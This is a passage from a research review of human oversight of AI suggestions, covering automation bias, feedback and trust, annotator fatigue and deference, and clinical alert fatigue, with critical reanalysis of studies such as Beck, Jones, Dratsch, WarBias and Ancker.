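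Ordinary learning can explain why a bad record changes a person's expectations of an advisor more than a good one does. Suppose a person expects the advisor to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of 10 past cases. Four right answers raise the estimate to 86%, and four wrong ones lower it to 57%, because 80% is further from 0% than from 100%.

The same arithmetic makes the 61% in the first experiment less surprising, even though those people had just watched the advisor fail four times. Their confidence in their own answer averaged about 21 on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty), which corresponds to roughly a 60% chance of being right. Someone who still gave the advisor a 57% chance of being right would have been close to indifferent between the two answers before reading its argument.

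### Noticing an error without distrusting the source

Even without feedback, people could partly tell good advice from bad. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they gave way in 81% of disagreements when the model argued for a true answer and in 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet in the fifth conversation, they followed the unhelpful model as readily as the helpful one. In the second experiment, participants rated the unhelpful advisor as wrong more often than the helpful one, but it persuaded just as many of them.

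Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. An annotator might likewise reject one suggestion and be no more careful with the next. This pattern is hard to reconcile with models in which each failure lowers trust, unless only failures that someone has confirmed count.

However, the design made learning without feedback unusually hard. In the first four conversations, every advisor agreed with the participant exactly twice, and participants had been wrong on exactly half of those questions, so they could not judge an advisor's quality by how often it agreed with them. In ordinary work, a competent reviewer will disagree more often with a bad assistant than with a good one, so the rate of disagreement is a rough signal of quality. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did learn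 to tell better human advisors from worse ones without feedback, though the advice took simpler forms.

The participants also had no financial reason to be accurate, and the model was instructed to persuade them with any argument, true or false, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to a labeling tool. The effect of feedback is better established, because it appeared with both conversations and hints under random assignment.

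### Right or wrong suggestions at the start

Beck and colleagues tested whether the assistant's first few suggestions affect later decisions. All annotators started with the same three company tables, but one group saw three correct suggestions and the other saw three wrong ones. Everyone then worked through the same seven tables in random order, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one. The researchers scored only these seven, for which both groups saw identical suggestions, so any difference between the groups would have come from the first three tables.

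The study found no meaningful difference in undercorrection, overcorrection or accuracy. With about 1,390 annotators in each group, the standard error of a difference in undercorrection is at most about two points, so the study would probably have detected an effect of five points.

Beck and colleagues suggest that annotators may have judged each table afresh, or may have arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples could not shift. A survey that 1,230 of the annotators had completed beforehand gives some support to the second explanation, since those with favorable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions than those with skeptical views.

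Three examples should change a person's estimate of the assistant's accuracy less when the person holds that estimate more firmly. If someone expects 80% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of 10 past cases, three right suggestions raise the estimate to 85% and three wrong ones lower it to 62%. With the weight of 100 past cases, the two estimates are 81% and 78%, a difference that might be too small to affect behavior.

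The lack of feedback could also explain the result. Beck and colleagues showed annotators three wrong suggestions but describe no feedback on individual answers, whereas people trained with deliberate failures learn that the assistant was wrong. Annotators could notice some errors on their own, such as miscopied numbers, but Jones and colleagues found that errors people noticed on their own did not lower their later reliance.

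### Why other studies found an effect of order

In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and co-authors, people who saw the system's strengths early were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors, according to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). People who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system.

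The studies differ in how much control people had over what they looked at. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, point out that participants in the 2021 study chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system's output. A good first impression might therefore have led them to inspect less. Beck's annotators had to answer every item, as annotators usually do.

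Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments, with 713 people in total, on a task that resembles annotation more closely. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an image classifier had supposedly drawn a box around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

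The order had a small but statistically significant effect on how closely people's boxes matched the classifier's, and no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought the classifier was. Order had no effect on agreement in the second experiment, where accuracy changed between two sessions and participants believed that the developers had updated the model in between. These results support the idea that order matters less when people must act on every item, although the task differed from the 2021 one in several other ways.

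Expertise may also influence how the timing of errors affects trust. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan asked 116 people to review 40 labels for photographs of insects and related animals, of which 19 were right and 21 wrong. In half the conditions, all the right labels came first, and in the other half, all the wrong ones did. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs. Among people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, those who saw the wrong labels first reported much lower average trust. Novices reported high trust in either order, which the researchers attribute to novices being unable to recognize the errors.

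That average alone does not show a lasting first impression. Suppose an even-handed person's trust always equals the share of labels that have been right so far. Over the eight ratings, this person's trust would average 80% if the right labels came first and 17% if the wrong labels came first, although both orders end at 47.5%. The changes in trust are better evidence. The even-handed person's trust would change by about the same amount in either order, falling by 52.5 points or rising by 47.5. Among the experienced participants, trust changed significantly more when the right labels came first, which suggests that trust recovered slowly after a bad start. However, the study measured ratings and confidence in the labels, not how often people would have kept a wrong label in real work.

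Expertise may substitute for feedback. An entomologist can recognize a wrong label confidently enough to draw conclusions about the classifier, while a novice would need to be told that the label was wrong. Beck's annotators had brief instructions and no special training, so they may have needed feedback as novices do.

Kahr and colleagues followed trust over repeated legal decisions in studies published in 2023 and 2024. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* reports that the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of the AI's errors all affected that trust. The result from Beck and colleagues therefore does not show that openings never matter. A direct test would repeat their design but reveal the correct answers to the first three tables to a random half of the annotators. If early errors create a first impression only when annotators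 get feedback, the opening should affect only that half.

### Ten correct suggestions before the first error

In the 2023 experiment *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system for classifying breast findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

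| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggested category that was too high.

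The design cannot show whether the ten correct suggestions made the radiologists more likely to accept the later errors, because all 27 saw those suggestions first. For example, radiologists might accept 75% of wrong suggestions from the first mammogram, or they might accept 40% at first and 75% after seeing ten correct suggestions. Both cases would produce the same results over the remaining 40 mammograms. Telling them apart requires a second group whose first ten suggestions include errors, and a comparison of both groups on the same later mammograms, as Beck and colleagues did with their tables.

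Comparing how radiologists responded to early and late errors among the 40 cases could show a change within that set, but the sample would be small. The five very experienced radiologists made only 60 decisions about wrong suggestions in total, or 30 in each half if the errors were evenly spread.

Reading times are also hard to interpret. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that the average time per mammogram fell over successive batches of ten. Radiologists may have sped up because they were checking less or because they were getting used to the software.

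The gap between the last two columns may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between the mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment on brain scans, dealt with this by having nine readers assess the same 20 cases with and without AI. On cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when they read alone and 23.3% when they saw the false finding. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. These figures are rough because each group made only 30 readings per condition, but the comparison with unassisted reading makes them a better measure of deference. They do not show whether deference grew during the experiment.

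Wrong suggestions may change where radiologists look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. An effect like this could appear with the first suggestion, without any history of successful use.

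*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as sources of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. That is a fair reading of the mammography results, which show that readers deferred strongly after the assistant started well, but not how much the good start contributed to their deference.

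### When the assistant gets worse partway through

An assistant's good record can lead people to trust it too much if its advice later gets worse. Liu examined this by reanalyzing a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which 100 people chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. After 20 of the 30 trials, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

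In the first group, the share of good final moves was 69.6% over trials 11 to 20. It fell to 20.8% in the five trials after the change and recovered to 32.8% in the last five. Players' initial choices, which they made before seeing the advice, showed no comparable fall, so the advice caused the loss, not a decline in their own play. Liu also found that, of the 48 players in this group who had done reasonably well before the change, only four (about 8%) regained 90% of their earlier performance by the end.

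A player who accepted every suggestion after the change would have made good moves 20% of the time, almost exactly the group's rate. Other mixtures of accepting and rejecting could produce the same figure, but players probably did not resist the advice much at first. Their later improvement shows that they adapted somewhat within ten trials.

The assistant's accuracy changed, so this is not drift in the strict sense. The result shows how slowly deference adjusts when it should fall. It does not show how much of the loss came from the assistant's earlier good record, because bad advice would also mislead a first-time user. Measuring that would require newcomers who started with the poor advice at trial 21 and faced the same positions.

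Changes in quality can also keep people alert. In an influential 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. People with the constant system missed many more of its failures, but only when they had other tasks to do. A busy reviewer may therefore check a steady assistant less than an erratic one. The chess players had twenty trials of steady quality before a single fall, so they had no earlier reason to expect it.

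### Who changes their mind after feedback

Feedback does not guarantee learning. Biswas and colleagues analyzed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each task. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Most of these estimates stayed the same after feedback.

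Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of effortful thinking, a general tendency to trust automation, and confidence and performance on the task did not predict whose estimates stayed flat throughout a task. The same person often updated in one task and not in another. Events in the session mattered more, and an estimate was more likely to change when the result surprised the person or when the AI had been wrong. Changes were also slightly more common in the first three trials of a task (36% to 37%) than in later trials (about 29% to 33%).

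People who never changed an estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials were about as far off as everyone else at the start of a task, with an average error of 29.5 points. By the end, the others had reduced their error to 21.1 points, while the error of those who never changed was still 29.5.

When people changed their estimates, they changed them by about as much as a rational learner would. Across all trials, a one-point change in the rational estimate went with a change of only 0.49 points in people's reports, compared with 0.95 points among the reports that changed. A weak average response can therefore be a mixture of strong responses and no response. The 0.95 figure leaves out the trials in which people kept the same estimate, so it is not evidence that people learn rationally once they pay attention.

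If everyone updated too little, a labeling team might only need to give more of the same feedback. If feedback often has no effect, more of it may not help much, and a running summary of the assistant's errors might work better than a correction after each item. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing such summaries but did not do so.

People's stated beliefs about an advisor also do not reliably predict whether they will follow it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, after four wrong answers and full feedback, participants rated the unhelpful advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its advice. A reviewer whose opinion of the assistant has fallen may likewise keep accepting its suggestions, so surveys of trust cannot replace tests with planted errors.

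### From a few dozen decisions to months of work

In the AI experiments in this section, each person made between 5 and 50 decisions with an assistant. An annotator who handles 60 items an hour passes 50 within the first hour and reaches 2,400 in a 40-hour week, so the experiments are most informative about that first hour. They show that many people defer heavily before they have any evidence about the assistant, which is relevant to new staff and newly installed tools. They also show that feedback can change deference within a few decisions.

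These experiments provide much less evidence about the slow processes that might operate over months. Participants saw errors often, because researchers need errors to measure undercorrection. Even in the mammography experiment, nearly a quarter of suggestions were wrong. Reviewers who have gone days without seeing an error may behave differently from people who have just seen three in a row.

These studies also do not show how long the effects of feedback last. Jones and colleagues measured reliance immediately after the last conversation, and note that real use may involve hundreds of interactions over months or years. People who learn that an advisor is unreliable might forget it by the next day, or they might become more certain of it as they see more evidence.

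A long history with an assistant could also make people slower to adjust when its accuracy changes. Suppose an assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and a reviewer estimates it by weighing all past cases equally. Their estimate drops to 90% after 25 more cases if they had seen 50 before the change, but only after 500 more if they had seen 1,000. On this model, the chess players, who had done only 20 trials, adapted much faster than an experienced reviewer would. A reviewer who gives most weight to the last few dozen cases would adapt equally fast after 50 cases or 1,000. Short experiments cannot distinguish between these two kinds of reviewer, because after 30 trials all of a person's experience with the assistant is recent.

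## Long sessions and successive rounds in annotation

Annotation projects run much longer than these experiments, and their software usually logs the time of every label. Researchers can use these logs to see how people's work changes over hundreds of items, but the logs rarely record which suggestions were wrong. The material, the workforce and the assistant also often change during a project.

### Fatigue without an assistant

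People's labels can change over a long project even when they see no suggestions. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and about 68% in the last.

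The students also began to repeat themselves. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a steady rise for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labeling, but a growing preference for one label would have the same effect. If tweets arrive in random order and an annotator uses each label on a share *p* of them, then:

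average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of *p*²)

The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets even if no one labeled on autopilot. For an annotator who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.85. The longer runs could therefore reflect different tweets, or a change in how the students separated negative from neutral, the two labels they most often disagreed about.

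Timing predicted agreement best. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, 0.80 when the labels were up to a day apart, and 0.65 when they were further apart. The three labels for a tweet were less than a day apart on average in the first two batches, and more than 20 days apart in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that university deadlines and exam preparation may have spread out the students' work.

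The sharp drop after one minute suggests an explanation besides fatigue, which should not make much difference between a gap of 30 seconds and a gap of 30 minutes. The students could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may have sat together and discussed the tweets. If so, conversation raised the early agreement, and part of the later decline came from working apart.

An assistant's suggestions could hide this kind of decline. If three tired annotators all accept the same suggestion, their labels agree perfectly, so a manager who monitors only agreement would not notice the decline.

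In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found much more stability on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked those written by others. The table covers people who completed at least 100 tasks of a given kind. Majority votes among workers decided what counted as accurate.

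| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by only about three points on average, up or down. The busiest 1% of image describers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. Their descriptions became slightly more formulaic, but Hata and colleagues did not find the large drop in quality they had expected.

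Unlike the students, these workers could stop whenever they liked. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 people, those whose work fell short of a strict standard tended to leave instead of improving. Hata and colleagues also compared the start and end of each person's whole time on a task. If accuracy fell every evening and recovered every morning, that comparison would not show it.

The people who checked questions and answers did the work most like reviewing an assistant's suggestions. Their accuracy was stable, but a worker could have stopped checking altogether without any visible change in accuracy. According to the majority votes, about 88% of the pairs that regular workers wrote were right. If that held for all pairs, a checker who approved everything unread would have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time. So would a checker who caught 60% of the wrong pairs and rejected 8%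 of the right ones.

### Fewer rejections after the twentieth card

*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) provides more direct evidence on machine-made items. It presents a benchmark that measures whether language models favor stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people. A Ukrainian language model wrote sets of three sentences: a stereotype, a sentence that counters it, and an unrelated sentence about the same group. In the second round of checking, 34 volunteers viewed the sets in a web application, one per card, and swiped to accept or reject each set.

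| Position in the session | Reviews | Rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 243 | 31.3% | 44.0 s |
| 6–10 | 155 | 24.5% | 28.2 s |
| 11–20 | 202 | 28.7% | 28.3 s |
| 21–50 | 188 | 9.6% | 19.9 s |
| 51 and later | 145 | 6.9% | 17.4 s |

Volunteers rejected about 29% of the sets among their first 20 cards and about 8% after that. However, the later data come from few people. Dividing the reviews by the number of positions gives about 49 sessions for each of the first five positions, but only about six for each position from 21 to 50. The volunteers who kept going might have been more lenient from the start.

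Makovska and colleagues checked this with the six annotators who had completed 40 or more reviews. These six did reject fewer sets overall, but each also rejected fewer after the 20th card than before it. If rejections were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six showing a fall would be 1 in 64. Some change within sessions is therefore likely, although six people are too few to show how common or how large it would be elsewhere.

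The order of the cards may explain much of the change. The application first showed sets that reviewers had disagreed about and that needed a third opinion, so a volunteer who opened it would start with whatever disputes had built up. It then showed a mixture of sets flagged in the first round and sets that needed one more review, followed by sets without any valid review.

Suppose an annotator consistently rejects 50% of contested sets and 8% of the others. If contested sets make up half of the first 20 cards and none of the later ones, their rejection rate falls from 29% to 8%, as in the table, without any change in how they judge. The real mixture was probably less extreme, but the abrupt fall after card 20 fits a change in the queue better than it fits gradual fatigue. Comparing early and late decisions on contested sets alone would show how much of the fall remains.

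Even if a fall remained after this comparison, it would not establish growing deference. The WarBias volunteers judged whether sentences sounded natural and served their purpose in the set, which is closer to editing than to checking a suggested label. They might have become more lenient toward any writer, human or machine, and no group reviewed human-written sentences for comparison. They might also have learned which small flaws mattered.

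The rejection rates also don't show whether the volunteers' judgment got worse. When two second-round volunteers reviewed the same set, they agreed on whether to accept it only 49.7% of the time, about what chance would produce, though many of these sets were contested. Some of the early rejections may have been mistakes. The application included control cards with planted errors, but volunteers reviewed only 109 of them, too few to measure reliably whether volunteers' detection of errors changed over a session.

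### Steady acceptance over two rounds

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, tested suggested labels over two rounds and found no rise in acceptance. (Tilman Beck led this study, and Jacob Beck led the experiment with emissions tables.) Twenty-one students labeled tweets by the attitude each tweet expressed toward measures against the pandemic. Each student labeled 100 tweets per round, including 30 control tweets that experts had already labeled.

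A group of seven students worked without help. A second group saw suggestions from a fixed model. The third group saw the same model's suggestions in the first round, but in the second round the researchers retrained the model on each student's own labels.

| Group | Acceptance, round 1 | Acceptance, round 2 | Accuracy on control tweets, round 1 | Accuracy on control tweets, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
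| No suggestions | – | – | 74% | 68% |
| Fixed model | 73% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Model retrained in round 2 | 68% | 69% | 84% | 82% |

Tilman Beck and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical. The students did not accept every suggestion; those with the fixed model, for example, changed 99 from "comment" to "unrelated". But the study had little power to detect a change in how often students accepted wrong suggestions.

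The suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of the control tweets in the second group and 94% in the third, so a student saw about two wrong suggestions among the 60 control tweets in the second group and about four in the third. Seven students who each see one wrong suggestion per round make only seven relevant decisions per round. If students accepted about half of the wrong suggestions, the standard error of the change between rounds would be about 27 percentage points, so even a rise from 40% to 80% could be due to chance.

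The model was probably so accurate on the control tweets because the researchers had built it from the same 200 expert-labeled tweets that supplied the controls. On expert-labeled tweets held out from training, it was right only 68% of the time. If it did equally well on the 140 new tweets that each student labeled, about 45 of its suggestions were wrong. So the study probably included many wrong suggestions, but nearly all were for tweets without expert labels.

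The acceptance rate across all tweets can stay nearly steady even when a student rejects more right suggestions and keeps more wrong ones. If the assistant is right 68% of the time, a student who rejects 10% of its right suggestions and keeps 37% of its wrong ones accepts 73% of all suggestions. If those two error rates rise to 15% and 44%, the student accepts 72%.

The accuracy figures are also ambiguous. In the second group, a student who accepted every suggestion on the control tweets would have scored 97%, so the group could have stayed accurate even if its members checked less. The unassisted students' accuracy fell by six points, possibly because of fatigue, but with only 210 labels per round, the drop could easily be due to chance.

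One student in the third group accepted almost every suggestion and averaged less than a second per tweet, while everyone else took at least seven seconds. Tilman Beck and colleagues removed this student's labels as faulty. Removing them makes sense when the aim is a clean dataset, but a study of deference should report results with and without such people, because extreme deference is part of what it measures.

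### Experts with and without suggestions on the same texts

Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, followed experts over more phases and kept an unassisted comparison group throughout. The experts marked reasoning steps, such as proposing a hypothesis or evaluating evidence, in texts by medical students and student teachers. Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts received suggestions.

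The experts accepted 56% of suggestions in medicine and 54% in teaching. These rates understate how often they took the model's label, because many of the suggestions they rejected had the right label but started or ended at the wrong word. The experts accepted fewer suggestions after the researchers switched to models trained on each person's own earlier work, but those models were less accurate, so the drop had an obvious cause other than drift.

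Comparing the experts' labels with the model's predictions is more informative, because all experts in a field labeled the same texts. The table shows how much more closely the assisted experts agreed with the main model than the unassisted experts, who never saw its predictions. On the scale used, 1 is complete agreement.

| Phase | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
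| First phase with suggestions | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Second phase with suggestions | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Third phase with suggestions | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Suggestions withdrawn | +0.07 | +0.02 |

Assisted and unassisted annotators differed as soon as suggestions appeared, and in both fields the gap was largest in the third phase. Growing deference would produce this pattern. But each figure compares two or three assisted people with two unassisted ones, so one person's habits could change it noticeably. Suggestions may also have influenced decisions more on some texts than on others.

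Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible, partly because an assisted and an unassisted expert agreed about as often as two unassisted experts did. This suggests that the influence was small compared with the ordinary disagreement between experts, but it does not show whether the influence grew.

After the suggestions stopped, half of the gap remained in medicine and almost none in teaching. The medical experts may have kept applying habits they had learned from the model. Wang and Baiocchi warn against switching assistance on and off because of this kind of carry-over.

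### Working faster

Annotators nearly always speed up, but that doesn't necessarily mean they check less. In the experiment with emissions tables, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that people averaged 71 seconds per table on the first three and 48 seconds on the other seven. Everyone started with the same three tables, which may have taken longer to read, and people were still getting used to the task.

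The time people spent on a table also didn't indicate whether they had noticed an error. They spent 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 on tables with right ones, and correct and incorrect answers took equally long. People who took longer over the whole task kept fewer wrong suggestions, after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. But they also rejected more right ones, so they may have been more inclined to reject suggestions in general, as well as more careful.

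The students who labeled Setswana tweets took a median of about 20 seconds between labels in training and under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second batches, while their agreement held steady. Their agreement fell most later, after their pace had leveled off.

An unassisted group shows how much of a speed-up comes from practice. In Schulz's study, medical experts with suggestions worked 35% faster than in earlier phases, and those without worked 21% faster. In teaching, the figures were 20% and 11%. The unassisted groups thus gained more than half as much speed as the assisted ones, although the four unassisted experts varied from 36% faster to 8% slower.

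### Time pressure and fatigue

A reviewer may hurry to meet a deadline or check less when tired, and the two may affect deference differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

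The researchers used a cutoff of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. They counted automation bias when an expert's own estimate had been on the correct side of the cutoff but the AI's estimate and the expert's assisted estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of assisted estimates both with and without a time limit, but the mistaken estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

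A simple model of advice-taking explains how errors can become larger without becoming more common:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

Here *w* is the weight the expert gives to the AI. Suppose the true figure and the expert's own estimate are both 30%, and the AI's estimate is 10%. With a weight of 0.3 the final estimate is 24%, and with a weight of 0.45 it is 21%. Both fall below the cutoff and each counts as one case of automation bias, but the error grows from 6 points to 9. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the estimates and found that the AI had more influence under time pressure, though the experts' own estimates still carried slightly more weight than the AI's.

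The finding that frequency did not rise is less certain. Each condition had 280 assisted estimates, so 7% is about 19 cases, and the study could have missed a real difference of two or three percentage points. Some experts might also have crossed the cutoff on a second attempt without any advice, since such estimates vary. The 7% rate is also not comparable with undercorrection, because its denominator includes estimates for which the AI was right.

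The experiment shows how having less time affects people over a short set of images. A time limit affects a rested person immediately and stops mattering once it is lifted, whereas fatigue builds up and should fade with rest. A tired annotator may have plenty of time but not use it. The result therefore does not show whether deference would rise in the fourth hour of unhurried work.

None of the studies described here randomly assigned session length or breaks to people working with an assistant. The WarBias application suggested a break every 25 cards to everyone, and Tilman Beck's students labeled at home at times they chose. A direct test could give a random half of annotators a 20-minute break after 200 items and compare how many planted errors each group accepts over the next 100 items. With 100 people per group and ten planted errors each, the standard error of the difference would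 be about two percentage points, not counting differences between people, so the test could detect a moderate effect of rest.

### When the assistant changes too

In many current tools, the assistant learns from the annotators' corrections. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that proposes boxes and descriptions for the objects in an image, such as the buttons on a phone screen. A person corrects the proposals, and the tool retrains its models after every five images. With phone screenshots, the share of proposals that people accepted unchanged rose from 0% in the first round to 77% by the twentieth, and the time per image fell.

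The tool's detector also became more accurate over the rounds, so acceptance would have risen even if reviewers' habits had stayed the same. If reviewers rejected 3% of correct proposals, a 77% acceptance rate could mean that the assistant was right 75% of the time and reviewers accepted 17% of its errors, or that it was right 65% of the time and they accepted 40% of its errors.

Retraining can also reinforce the errors that deference lets through. If an annotator keeps accepting boxes that are slightly too large, those boxes become training data, and the next version of the model draws more of them. The tool has a second model that looks for suspicious annotations, but Zhang and colleagues train it to treat accepted annotations as good and artificially altered copies as bad, so it would tend to miss errors that annotators regularly accept.

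In Tilman Beck's study, average acceptance of suggestions stayed level with the retrained models, but the differences between students widened. One student whose personal model had changed relatively little accepted the most suggestions. It is unclear whether this student was lenient and so gave the model few corrections to learn from, or whether the model already suited the student and so received few corrections. To separate students' behavior from the models', researchers could save an early version of each model and mix some of its suggestions into later rounds.

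*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system deployed at Uber AI Solutions that checks annotators' work against written rules as they go and flags possible violations. Over a month, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged errors. This overall figure doesn't show whether acceptance rose or fell during the month. Malreddy and colleagues also note that annotators' learning, changes to the interface and shifts in the mix of projects may have influenced it.

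They describe the other 18% of flags as false alarms that annotators dismissed. This assumes that the annotators were right each time, which a study of deference needs to test. On an artificial benchmark, only 62% to 67% of the system's flags were right, and the figure was 40% for subjective rules such as keeping a professional tone. If the overall benchmark figure also held in real work, annotators must have accepted roughly half of the false flags or more. But each benchmark conversation contained exactly one planted violation, and flags would be right more often if real conversations contained more violations. Independent experts would need to judge a sample of flags from each week to show whether annotators accepted more false ones as the month went on.

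## Clinical decision support over months and years

Most annotation projects end within months, but clinicians have worked with automated advice for decades. The longest-running data concern warnings and reminders in electronic health records, which a clinician can accept or *override* (dismiss). Later research covers software that marks suspicious areas on a scan or live video.

### Drug alerts and reminders

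Traditional alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning clinicians when a new prescription could interact with a drug the patient already takes. *Alert fatigue* usually means that clinicians who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. Their deference falls, and this causes harm when they overcorrect and ignore alerts that matter.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians who received alerts about an ongoing clinical trial for 36 weeks. According to a trade-press summary, Health Data Management's *Study*, physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first. The response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks before leveling off at about 35%. (The 2.7% is a relative decline. Had it continued for all 36 weeks, the rate would have ended near 31%.)

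The rate at which physicians referred patients to the trial fell further, from about 33% to 9%. Fatigue may not explain all of this decline, because physicians probably refer the most suitable patients first. Later alerts would then increasingly be for patients who had declined or whom the physician had already ruled out. A comparison with physicians who received their first alert in week 30 would separate the effect of exposure from this change in patients.

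*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of New York health centers responded to about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts from January 2010 to June 2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders for at least six months each to see whether acceptance declined with exposure. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65. Many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the fall. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. This is evidence against rapid habituation to a particular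 reminder. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become less responsive to alerts in general before any of the six appeared.

The number of alerts seemed to matter more than the time since their introduction. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of *repeats*, reminders the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

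Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them. However, their analysis mostly compares clinicians with one another, so it does not measure how individual clinicians changed over time. Low acceptance could also cause repeated reminders. If each patient visits three times a year and a reminder returns until the clinician accepts it, a clinician who accepts half of all reminders sees an average of 1.75 per patient, of which 43% are repeats. A clinician who accepts a fifth sees 2.44, of which 59% are repeats. Clinicians with low acceptance would therefore see more reminders and a larger share of repeats even if nobody was fatigued.

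Clinicians may also have good reasons to override repeated reminders. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who overrode a vaccine reminder because the patient was already vaccinated would have the same reason at the next visit.

### Whether the ignored alerts were right

Ancker and colleagues could not review 1.6 million alerts by hand, so they do not know how many overrides were mistakes, but researchers have checked this in smaller studies. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. In the studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate, pharmacists or physicians usually compared them with guidelines and patients' charts.

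| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, across studies |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 44%–89% |
| Kidney function | 27%–88% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 14%–57% |

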